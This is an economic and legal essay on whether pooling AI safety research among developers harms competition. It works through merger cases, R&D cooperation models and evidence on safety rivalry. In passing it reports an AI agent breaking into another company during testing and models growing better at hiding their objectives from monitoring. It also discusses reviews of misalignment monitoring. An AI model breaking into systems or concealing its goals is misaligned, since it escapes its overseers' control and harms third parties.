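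A promise to share results also weakens the incentive to do research by removing the exclusive lead that the earlier $10 million example depended on. The merged Dow and DuPont could still have kept a new active ingredient from Bayer and Syngenta. Petit reports the Commission's estimate that patents and related protection can keep a pesticide exclusive for up to about 15 years after its first approval. A pool member that must share each discovery immediately has no such period. In this respect, a pool could discourage research more than a merger would.

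How much pooling harms innovation depends on how long a developer's lead would have lasted without it. Safety researchers publish much of their work and move between companies, and rivals can sometimes work out a safeguard from the way a model behaves. If a developer could have kept a new technique to itself for only three months, it would lose three months of advantage by promising to share it immediately. That is much less than 15 years, though it may matter in an industry that replaces its leading models several times a year. A pool could also let members delay sharing work that is not urgent.

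The concern about overlapping projects applies to pooled safety research only if the members decide together who studies what. Suppose one company agrees to work on safeguards against biological weapons while another works on safeguards against cyberattacks, and each closes its team in the other's field, much as the merged Dow and DuPont might have closed overlapping projects. If the companies only exchange findings, each can keep both teams, although it may be tempted to let the other do the work.

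One early European case comes closer to a safety pool than Dow/DuPont. In the 1990s the vaccine makers Pasteur Mérieux and Merck set up a joint venture that would take over their vaccines only for late-stage trials. Each company kept control of its own basic research, but a joint committee would discuss both companies' research, including new discoveries. The Commission examined whether this would lead them to coordinate their investments and do less work on some future vaccines. It allowed the venture because it expected efficiency gains. Petit cites the legal scholar Marcus Glader, who considered the case an extreme example of this kind of analysis and "certainly not the typical situation".

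So an authority can worry about research even when the companies stay separate, but it has to find the harm in what they tell each other or decide together, since it cannot infer it from common ownership. Large mergers need the Commission's approval in advance and are hard to undo, which is why it had to predict what Dow and DuPont would do years later. By contrast, companies that make an agreement under Article 101 judge for themselves whether it is lawful, and an authority can step in afterwards, when it may have evidence of what happened. Members can also leave a pool, although a company that has disbanded its own safety team would need time to rebuild it.

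### What an inquiry into AI safety would examine

An authority that followed Dow/DuPont would start by dividing safety research into targets, which might include stopping models from helping to build weapons and protecting AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The authority would then list the companies working on each target. The boundaries would be harder to draw than for pesticides, where a crop and a pest identify a target fairly well. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could classify the same team's work as research on either safety or usefulness.

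For each target, the authority would want to know how many researchers a company employs, how much computing power they get and which projects it has started or ended. Patents would probably be less useful than they were for pesticides, because much safety research appears in papers or stays inside the company. Citations to papers could partly replace them, but they would understate the work of a company that keeps its best safeguards secret. That company would also have the most to lose from a promise to share them.

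Counting researchers would not show which companies push the others to innovate. When Seagate bought Samsung's hard disk business, the Commission dismissed the concern about innovation because it regarded Samsung as a "trend follower" that rarely brought out new products first. In a pool of one inventive laboratory and two followers, unlike a pool of three inventive ones, the main question is whether the inventive laboratory will keep inventing once it has to share. The followers may copy more without doing less research.

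The size of the unsolved problem also matters. When Glaxo and Wellcome merged in 1995, both were working on HIV, but the Commission had little concern because no definitive treatment existed and other companies around the world were still looking for one. A company that found a cure could have patented it and sold it for years, so the potential profit was enough to keep them all searching. AI safety also has large unsolved problems, but if members of a safety pool must share their solutions, each gains less from finding one. Unsolved problems then offer less reassurance that members will keep trying to solve them.

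Internal documents would probably be the most important evidence. Suppose a manager at one developer asks for more staff because a rival's new model resists jailbreaks better and a large customer has noticed. That is direct evidence that the rival's research drives the company's own, and exchanging safeguards could weaken that pressure. If the manager asks for the same staff because of an accident or a new legal requirement, that reason would remain under a pool. Documents written before anyone proposed the pool deserve more weight, since companies that expect an investigation choose their words carefully.

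The authority would also look for internal plans that mention the pool. A budget that cuts a safety team because "the others will cover this" would be the closest equivalent to the plans for lower spending that the Commission cited against Dow and DuPont, while moving the same people to a neglected problem would support Petit's point about redirection. A pesticide takes about a decade to develop, and the Commission had only a forecast for Dow and DuPont. AI developers can add a new safeguard to a product within months, so an authority could compare budgets and projects from the year before a pool began with those from the year after.

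## Whether AI developers compete on safety

The argument that pooling safety research does harm starts from the premise that developers compete on safety and that someone benefits when they do. For now, the evidence on this premise comes from what developers publish and promise, and from other industries in which firms can compete on safety. Internal documents might show how often a developer improves its safeguards because a rival has done so, but an authority would have to obtain them first.

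### What counts as competing on safety

Firms compete on safety when buyers value it, buyers can observe it, and a firm that becomes safer gains enough to cover the cost. All three conditions would hold for a bank choosing a model to answer its account holders' questions. The bank cares a great deal whether somebody could trick the model into revealing another person's balance, and it can spend a few weeks trying to do so before it signs a contract. The developer with the best protection has a good chance of winning the contract, at least until its rivals catch up.

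A bank has little reason to pay extra for the model that would be least useful to a terrorist trying to make a pathogen. The bank would suffer no more than anyone else from an attack, and even if it wanted to help prevent one, the terrorist could still use the riskier model it refused to buy. It would also struggle to check a developer's claims about this risk, since few banks employ people who can test a model's knowledge of virology.

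Buyers may pay to avoid harm to themselves, such as leaked data or an agent that deletes the wrong files, but they mostly will not pay to prevent harm to third parties. Some failures can cause both kinds of harm. If a shop's chatbot explains how to make explosives, it endangers other people and also embarrasses the shop, even if nobody follows the instructions.

Developers have their own reasons to fear a disaster, but a company cannot lose more than everything it owns, so any damage beyond that costs it nothing extra. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little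 about the risks to people other than investors. A prospectus exists to inform investors, but customers also tend to ask little about those wider risks.

### Evidence that rivalry raises safety

Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can build powerful AI responsibly and so raises the standard that people expect of other companies. He restated the idea in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had listed ways in which Anthropic seemed to be giving up its caution. In the reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, including supporting SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and building strong safeguards against biological misuse. He added that the strategy works far better when the company practising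 it is at the frontier.

The list is good evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but it doesn't clearly show that Anthropic competes on safety. If strict biological safeguards lose Anthropic money, its customers are not paying for them. Rivals may still copy the safeguards to avoid embarrassment or because lawmakers make them mandatory. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, add that a company known for safety may earn a "trust premium" that attracts talented staff and partners as well as customers. These pressures depend mostly on a company's reputation, so a pool would leave many of them in place as long as outsiders could still tell which member had done what.

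The spread of safety frameworks looks like a result of the race to the top, but governments also contributed. In these documents, a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that year and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first ones that month. The deadline explains this timing better than competition with Anthropic for customers does.

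Demand from business customers is stronger evidence that developers compete on safety. Futurum's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites buyer surveys in which companies adopting generative AI report persistent problems with reliability and security. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to solve those problems. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also rewarded companies for building better alignment tools. This is plausible where misbehaviour makes a product worse. A coding agent that ignores its instructions is annoying to use, so its developer would want to fix it even if nobody worried about catastrophe. The argument doesn't extend to misuse, such as a model following a terrorist's instructions, because the model is doing what its user wants.

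Public scorecards are meant to make the comparison easier. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts grades the leading developers. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep very capable AI under control. Journalists and job applicants can quote these grades, but they seem less likely to affect sales much, given that OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic at the time.

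Some of the most costly precautions seem to have little to do with rivals. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed significant progress in hacking and autonomous coding, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research systems. X-Risk Daily also reports that an OpenAI agent had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing in July. OpenAI was responding to its own test results and accident, and it would have the same reasons to be careful if it pooled its safety research.

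### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Several developers state in their frameworks that they may do less on safety if a competitor does less. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a model's "marginal risk" compared with competitors' models. Marginal risk is how much a model increases danger above some baseline. A model that helps people make weapons adds a lot of risk compared with a world without AI, but it may seem to add almost none compared with a rival's model that already gives the same help.

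Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. Under the broader October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It dropped that sentence in September but kept a milder version. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, with more conditions than the others. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". The wording in the Meta, Microsoft and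 Amazon frameworks is vaguer.

The reasoning behind the clauses has some merit. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, blocking the same request on another may achieve little, and the money might do more good elsewhere. But this assumes that the terrorist knows about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, so a second careless developer would harm more people. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control, where a second such model could double the risk. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company asking its regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

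These clauses make each developer's safeguards depend on the behaviour of the least careful one. If one developer relaxes its safeguards, others could quickly follow, or many small relaxations could add up unnoticed. A pool would directly affect this form of rivalry, but it is not obvious in which direction. If its members tested each other's models, that could prevent a developer from lowering its safeguards because it misjudged a rival's. But the same tests would supply the rigorous confirmation that OpenAI needs before it can use its clause.

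Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a commitment in the original that could have stopped it from releasing a model. The new version instead sets public safety goals against which the company grades itself, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others keep moving fast. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

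This is probably the clearest evidence that rivalry can lower safety, because a senior executive gave competition as the reason for abandoning a safeguard. It does not show that Anthropic has since released a model it would previously have held back. However, Anthropic's prospectus also suggests that rivalry can lower safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that the plan in Amodei's September essay, apart from bringing in outside evaluators, depends on the rest of the industry taking part.

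Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it delayed training a new base model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A stolen model could do a great deal of harm, but Anthropic would also lose its most valuable property, so this expensive delay is easier to justify to shareholders than a pause that mainly protects other people.

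Testing before release may be getting worse too. Criddle (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. This suggests that testers need time to find problems that nobody has thought to automate a test for.

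### A model of the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use a mathematical model to explain why rivalry might have this effect. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that AGI might cause a catastrophe. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows development.

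The model's main result is that when a fixed amount of resources is split among more competitors, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. A firm with one rival can take some precautions and still have a fair chance of winning. With nine rivals, its chance is already slim, and each month it spends on safety reduces that chance by a larger proportion. It also has less reason to be cautious, because another firm will probably build the system that decides everyone's fate.

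The model also has a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it builds AGI than if nobody does. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200, and that otherwise the winner gains 100. A firm that wins can expect to gain 60 and lose 80, for a net loss of 20, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins, the firm still faces the expected loss of 80, with no chance of the gain. If somebody is going to build AGI anyway, each firm is better off by 60 if it wins than if a rival does, so they all race. As Dziuda puts it in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

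Giving every firm more computing power and staff always brings AGI closer. It can also make the outcome safer if the number of firms is below the same critical number, because there is then enough for both speed and safety, but it makes the outcome more dangerous if there are more firms than that.

These results conflict with the counting rules that competition agencies use. Under the 1995 guidelines, four capable outsiders are a reason to leave an agreement alone, because they keep up the pressure to innovate. In the Chicago model, four more competitors increase the incentive to cut corners. Both approaches can be right, because they deal with different kinds of safety. In the model, safety brings a firm no customers and only reduces the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone. The model therefore describes third-party harm reasonably well, but it describes the market for reliable coding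 agents poorly. Its assumption that the first firm to finish takes an enormous prize is also open to doubt, since the leading laboratories have so far tended to match each other's advances within months.

A further result is that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Kaplan's argument about Anthropic's change of policy assumes that competitors would carry on regardless. Their response depends on whether they believe the commitment. A policy that the company can rewrite is not very credible, and a binding agreement or a law would be more so. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this as a reason why AI companies might sincerely ask for regulation. The FTC's chairman saw such requests as an attempt to keep out new competitors, though a company could easily have both motives.

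### What buyers can observe

Developers' commitments will not slow rivals, and their safeguards will not win customers, if nobody can verify them. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes another model, *Racing to Ruin*, by researchers at MIT and Columbia. In the model, two competing firms can slow down if they can see some of each other's progress and can regard each other as trustworthy and rational.

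Anthropic publishes more about its risks than most companies do, so it is a good test of how much outsiders can learn. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It claims that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning dangerous skills that they could use without anyone noticing. A hospital or bank considering buying Claude cannot check this claim.

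METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, was better placed to assess the risk because it saw the internal version of Anthropic's report, which includes evidence that Anthropic left out of the public one. Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the unpublished examples also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

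A customer who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. To its credit, Anthropic did not veto or redact the review, though it had the right to do either. But the reviewers saw no evidence beyond the internal report, so they could not check how well it matched the company's actual practice. If specialists who had read a confidential document were still unsure, ordinary buyers cannot be expected to rank three developers on their monitoring.

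Anthropic has since expanded outside access, giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. In November the team published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

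That may be a good reason, and even an admirable one from a safety point of view, but it means that rivalry helps keep buyers from seeing how safe a developer is. The prospectus adds that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure their alignment. If Anthropic can't measure a model's alignment, buyers can hardly do so.

Failures that affect customers are much easier to see. A company can run two agents on a copy of its own systems, hide malicious instructions in a few web pages and count how often each agent follows them. Other customers will also tell it about outages and leaks.

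### Hospitals and emission tests

England has tried hospital competition twice, with opposite results. In the 1990s the National Health Service made hospitals compete for contracts from the public bodies that bought care for patients. Prices were negotiable, and hospitals' death rates were not public until 1999. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, measured quality by deaths after heart attacks and compared hospitals with nearby rivals to hospitals with few. Where there was more competition, death rates got worse, but waiting times, which buyers could see, got shorter. The hospitals appear to have shortened waiting times by sacrificing aspects of care that buyers did not notice.

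In 2006 a reform let patients choose their hospital for planned treatment. The government now fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals could not attract patients by being cheaper, and patients had more information about quality. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that heart attack death rates fell faster after the reform in areas where hospitals had more competition, by about 0.3 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of extra competition. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that a 10% fall in market concentration was associated with a fall of about 3% in the heart attack death rate.

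Critics of these later studies, including Pollock and colleagues in *The Lancet*, objected that people having heart attacks go wherever the ambulance takes them, so patient choice could not have saved them. The economists had used heart attacks partly because hospitals cannot select the healthier patients in such emergencies, and they treated the death rate as a sign of how well the whole hospital was run. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain how competition would reduce deaths.

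AI developers are more like the hospitals in the 1990s. They set their own prices, and customers can easily compare cost, speed and ability but not protection against catastrophe. Competition would probably improve the qualities customers can easily compare, and might take resources away from protection against catastrophe.

In vehicle emission testing, customers do not want the safer service. Private garages in New York State test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust would prefer an honest test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Drivers could tell which garages were lenient and rewarded them for it, although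 such leniency was illegal. The data show an association, and garages do not choose their locations at random, but the loss of customers after a failed test fits the explanation that competition caused the leniency.

Safety restrictions can lose an AI developer customers. A biologist whose harmless question sets off a safety filter may try a competitor's model, which gives the developer a reason to loosen the filter. The largest customer so far to object to a developer's limits is the US government. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow all lawful military uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

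### Which rivalry is worth protecting

The first premise holds for some parts of AI safety and fails for others.

| Part of safety | Who bears most of the harm | What buyers can observe | Effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting data, resisting malicious instructions, avoiding costly mistakes by agents | Customers | A good deal, from trials and incidents | Probably raises safety |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Customers and third parties | Something, if testers publish comparable results | Mixed |
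| Refusing to help with weapons or cyberattacks | Third parties | Mainly the harmless requests that a model refuses | Weak, and may lower safety |
| Keeping very capable models under human control | Everyone | Almost nothing | Probably lowers safety |

An antitrust authority should therefore be most careful about agreements covering the first row, where the developer with the best defence can sell it. The last two rows cover the work that supporters of pooling usually have in mind, where there is much less competition for a pool to damage. A pool might even create competition there if members tested each other's safeguards against weapons misuse and published the results.

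The categories in the table can overlap in practice. Training a model to ignore malicious instructions on a web page may use much the same methods as training it not to act against its developer's wishes. An agreement to share all research on control could therefore also cover a technique that was winning one member business customers. Developers would need to say in advance which findings they will share, but their best ideas may fit both a category they share and one they don't.

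## How pooling changes what each developer spends on safety

The second premise of the argument for harm is that a developer in a pool has less reason to invest in safety. Economists have studied the general version of this claim since the 1980s, when the United States and the European Community loosened their competition rules for joint research. Their models mostly describe manufacturers looking for cheaper ways to make the same product, so they need some adjusting to fit AI safety. The models show that an agreement between rivals can increase or reduce the amount of research they do, depending mainly on what they share and how much an improvement is worth once they all have it.

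### When a joint budget raises research

The model behind most later work comes from d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much research to do, and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit, and part of the benefit leaks to the other firm. If firm 1 does an amount of research x₁ and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's cost per unit is

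A − x₁ − βx₂

Here A is the cost without any research, and β is the spillover, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much firm 1 benefits from its rival's research relative to its own. An amount of research x costs γx²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The market price is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output.

Once the research is done, each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. Firm 1's output is then

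q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The last term matters most to the argument because it measures how firm 2's research affects firm 1. The research makes firm 2 a tougher competitor, which takes sales from firm 1, but it also leaks to firm 1 and lowers firm 1's costs. Firm 1 is worse off overall if β is below one half, because the lost sales outweigh the savings, and better off if β is above one half.

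A firm that sets its own budget ignores this effect on its rival and does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the firms set their research budgets together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The second formula is the first with 1 + β in place of 2 − β. The joint budget therefore produces more research when the spillover, β, is above one half, because 1 + β is then larger than 2 − β. With invented figures of a − A = 10 and bγ = 2, each firm does 2.6 units of research alone and 1.6 under a joint budget when the spillover is 0.2. When the spillover is 0.8, each does 1.8 alone and 3.1 under a joint budget.

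Firms that also agree on how much to sell do even more research when spillovers are large, because they keep more of the gain, but they sell less than firms that cooperate only on research. In a correction under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) fixed a misprinted inequality and explained that when spillovers are small (β of 0.4 or less), firms that compete throughout do at least as much research as firms that cooperate on research alone or on both research and sales. All these arrangements produce less research than would be best for society.

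The correction also says that spillovers are larger for general, early-stage research than for work on a specific application, and that results are easier to reuse when products are alike. For AI safety, this probably means large spillovers for ideas and small ones for engineering. A paper showing that some training method teaches models to hide their intentions is useful to any developer that reads it. A filter that one company has tuned on its own users' conversations is much less useful to a company with different users and a different model. The second premise is therefore weakest for the general research that developers already tend to publish.

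The 1988 model is awkward to apply to a safety pool because it assumes the same spillover whether or not the firms cooperate. Cooperating firms agree on how much research to do, but they share no more of their findings than they would otherwise. Most proposals for pooling safety research involve at least sharing the findings.

### Sharing results without sharing costs

In 1992 the economists Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang treated sharing results and setting budgets as separate decisions. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, defines the three resulting kinds of agreement. In an "R&D cartel", firms set their research budgets together but keep their results to themselves, as in the 1988 model. In a "research joint venture", they share all their results but each decides alone how much to spend. In an "RJV cartel", they set budgets together and share all their results.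 The word "cartel" is misleading, since the firms still compete for customers under all three agreements.

Kamien, Muller and Zang found that firms which share results but keep separate budgets make less technical progress than firms with no agreement. But *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) restates their earlier finding that sharing results and having a joint budget together lead to lower prices than sharing alone, a joint budget alone or no cooperation.

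Sharing alone does badly because members can free ride, or benefit from research without paying for it. A member that has promised its results to everyone pays the full cost of its research but receives only part of the benefit, and it gets the other members' results for free, so it would rather they did the work. Hinloopen points out that members can avoid this problem, at least inside the group, by agreeing to split the cost before the research begins, as in the earlier $10 million example.

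Hinloopen, however, describes several situations in which firms with a joint budget would choose to do less research. If competition for customers is so strong that buyers receive nearly all the benefit of an improvement, the firms can save money by agreeing not to make it. The same applies if a new product would only replace one they already sell, or if only the first firm to succeed would make a profit. AI companies that match each other's prices and features within weeks may well be in the first situation.

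Someone also has to check that members spend what they promised. Most of these models assume that firms can write research spending into a contract, but Cabral (2000) does not. Members of an AI safety pool could easily verify payments into a common fund, but it would be much harder to verify how many hours another company's researchers spend on safety, particularly when the same work also makes the model more useful. Members might therefore agree to a joint budget but spend as if they were only sharing results.

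### Research that makes the product more attractive

A safer AI model is usually no cheaper to run, so research that lowers costs is an imperfect comparison. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, provide a closer one by modeling two firms that invest in making their products more sustainable, which customers will pay extra for. The model could apply to safety wherever buyers value safety and can observe it.

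The price that firm 1 can charge is a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂, where v₁ is how sustainable its product is and q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs. In this model γ measures how similar the products are, from near 0 for products that hardly compete to near 1 for almost identical ones. Reaching a level v costs rv²/2. If k is the cost of making each unit, then firms that compete throughout choose

v = 4(a − k) / [r(2 − γ)(2 + γ)² − 4]

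and firms that set their sustainability levels together, while still competing on output, choose

v = 2(a − k) / [r(2 + γ)² − 2]

When γ is zero, the two formulas give the same answer because neither firm can take the other's customers. As the products become more alike, coordination reduces investment more. With a − k = 10, r = 2 and γ = 0.8, competing firms choose 2.7 and coordinating firms choose 1.5. Coordinating firms invest less because they set their investments together and so have no incentive to take each other's customers. The European Commission worried about the same loss of business stealing in the Dow/DuPont merger, but here it happens without a merger.

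Schinkel and Spiegel compare four arrangements and find that firms invest least in sustainability when they coordinate on it alone. Firms invest most when they fix their output together and compete on sustainability, because quality is then the only way left to win customers. This is a weak argument for output cartels, which harm consumers under a wide range of assumptions. But it counts against the authorities' policy of telling companies to cooperate on a public goal and compete on everything else, which Schinkel and Spiegel say "may be misguided".

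Their result also depends on spillovers. They consider the possibility that one firm's investment makes customers think better of both firms, perhaps because people hear that the industry has improved without knowing which company did the work. If s is the share of the benefit that reaches the rival, coordination raises investment above the competitive level when s exceeds γ/2. This threshold is about one half for nearly identical products, as in the 1988 model, and 0.2 for products with a γ of 0.4.

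For AI safety, s depends on whom customers blame. If one company's agent leaks a bank's records, other banks will probably switch to a competitor, so s is low and coordination is likely to reduce safety effort. If an AI system helps someone carry out a massacre, the public may turn against the whole industry. Each developer then benefits from its rivals' precautions, and setting safety budgets together could raise them. The economic model leaves out harm to people who are not customers, which is a serious omission in the massacre example and a smaller one in the bank example.

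### Two labs looking for the same safeguard

Safety research often either works or fails, so a model in which labs choose how likely they are to succeed is useful. *A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation* (Federico, Langus and Valletti, 2017) uses one to study mergers. That model started the economic dispute over Dow/DuPont, and a small version of it can also represent a pool.

Suppose two labs are looking for the same safeguard. Each chooses the probability e that its own team will find it, at a cost of 75e². A lab earns 100 if it alone has the safeguard, 40 if both labs have it, and nothing if it doesn't have it. The figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

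**Rivals.** Lab 1's expected profit is

e₁[100(1 − e₂) + 40e₂] − 75e₁²

For each unit of probability, raising e₁ slightly brings in 100 − 60e₂ and costs 150e₁. Lab 1 raises e₁ until the two are equal. The labs are identical, so both choose the same e, and 100 − 60e = 150e. This gives e = 100/210, or about 0.48. The chance that at least one lab succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)², or about 0.73. The chance that both succeed is e², or about 0.23.

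**A merged owner.** One company now owns both teams and earns 100 from any success. A second success adds nothing. Its profit is

100[1 − (1 − e)²] − 150e²

This is highest when 200(1 − e) = 300e, so e = 0.40 for each team. The chance that at least one team succeeds then falls to 0.64.

**A pool that shares results and sets budgets jointly.** If either team succeeds, both labs get the safeguard and earn 80 between them. Their combined profit is

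80[1 − (1 − e)²] − 150e²

It is highest when 160(1 − e) = 300e, so e = 160/460, or 0.35. The chance that at least one lab succeeds is 0.57, and either lab's success protects both.

**A pool that shares results but has no joint budget.** Lab 1 pays for its own research and receives 40 if either team succeeds, so its profit is

40[1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)] − 75e₁²

The lab now stops when 40(1 − e₂) = 150e₁, which gives e = 40/190, or 0.21. The chance of success is 0.38, compared with 0.57 under the joint-budget pool. The difference is the effect of free riding, because this lab counts a gain of 40 from each success and the joint-budget pool counted 80.

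The labs could also set budgets together without sharing anything. Their combined profit would then be 200e − 270e², and they would choose e = 200/540, or 0.37.

| Arrangement | Each team's chance of success | At least one team succeeds | Both labs protected | Profit per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 17.0 |
| Joint budgets, no sharing | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 18.5 |
| Sharing, separate budgets | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 11.7 |
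| Sharing and joint budgets | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 13.9 |
| Merged owner, using the result in both products | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 20.0 |

Each team tries less hard in every pool than it would as a rival, so the second premise holds in this example. But the pool with a joint budget still more than doubles the chance that both labs are protected, because it makes better use of whatever the labs discover, even though discovery is less likely.

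The labs earn more than they would as rivals if they agree to limit their research and share nothing, which is worse for safety on both measures. They earn less than they would as rivals in either kind of sharing pool, so companies that cared only about profit would not voluntarily share this safeguard. An antitrust authority should be suspicious if such companies proposed to coordinate their safety budgets without sharing results. A member of a sharing pool would also be tempted to keep a discovery secret, since it would then earn 100 instead of 40.

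Suppose that each lab earns only 5 when both have the safeguard, because the safeguard was valuable only as a selling point. The rivals' condition becomes 100 − 95e = 150e, so e = 0.41. At least one succeeds with probability 0.65, and both do with probability 0.17. In the joint-budget pool, a success is worth 10 to the two labs together, so they choose e = 20/320, or 0.06, and the chance of success falls to 0.12. The pool now makes it less likely that at least one lab has the safeguard, and also less likely that both do, because its members gain almost nothing from a safeguard that everyone has.

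The answer therefore depends on whether a safeguard still earns labs money when they all have it. If each lab earns v in that case and the other figures stay the same, the joint-budget pool protects both labs more often than rivalry does once v is above about 7. That threshold is low, and many safeguards probably exceed it. For example, a hospital that won't let any AI agent access its patient records may start buying from several developers once they all have a safeguard that protects the records, which would create new sales for all of them. A safeguard that only moves existing customers from one developer to another may not reach the threshold.

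At these costs, the pool never makes discovery more likely, even if v is 100, because a second success is worth nothing to its members, whereas each rival wants its own. This difference matters less when research is harder, because both teams seldom succeed at once. If the cost is 200e² instead of 75e², the pool is more likely than the rivals to find the safeguard when v is above about 59. As research gets harder still, this threshold falls towards 50, where two protected labs together earn as much as one would alone. A well-funded pool might therefore improve the chance of solving the most difficult safety problems, provided that the solution is valuable to every member.

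### What the merger models add

Federico and colleagues model competition among more than two labs. When two of them merge, the merged company reduces its effort and the others increase theirs. Total effort falls if there are few enough labs. In one numerical illustration, the threshold was 30, far more than the number of companies that train the most capable AI models. They also find that consumers are always worse off, partly because the two merged labs no longer compete with each other on price. But they note that their result assumes the merger creates no efficiencies or spillovers. Creating spillovers is the main purpose of a safety pool, so their conclusion about mergers may not apply to pools.

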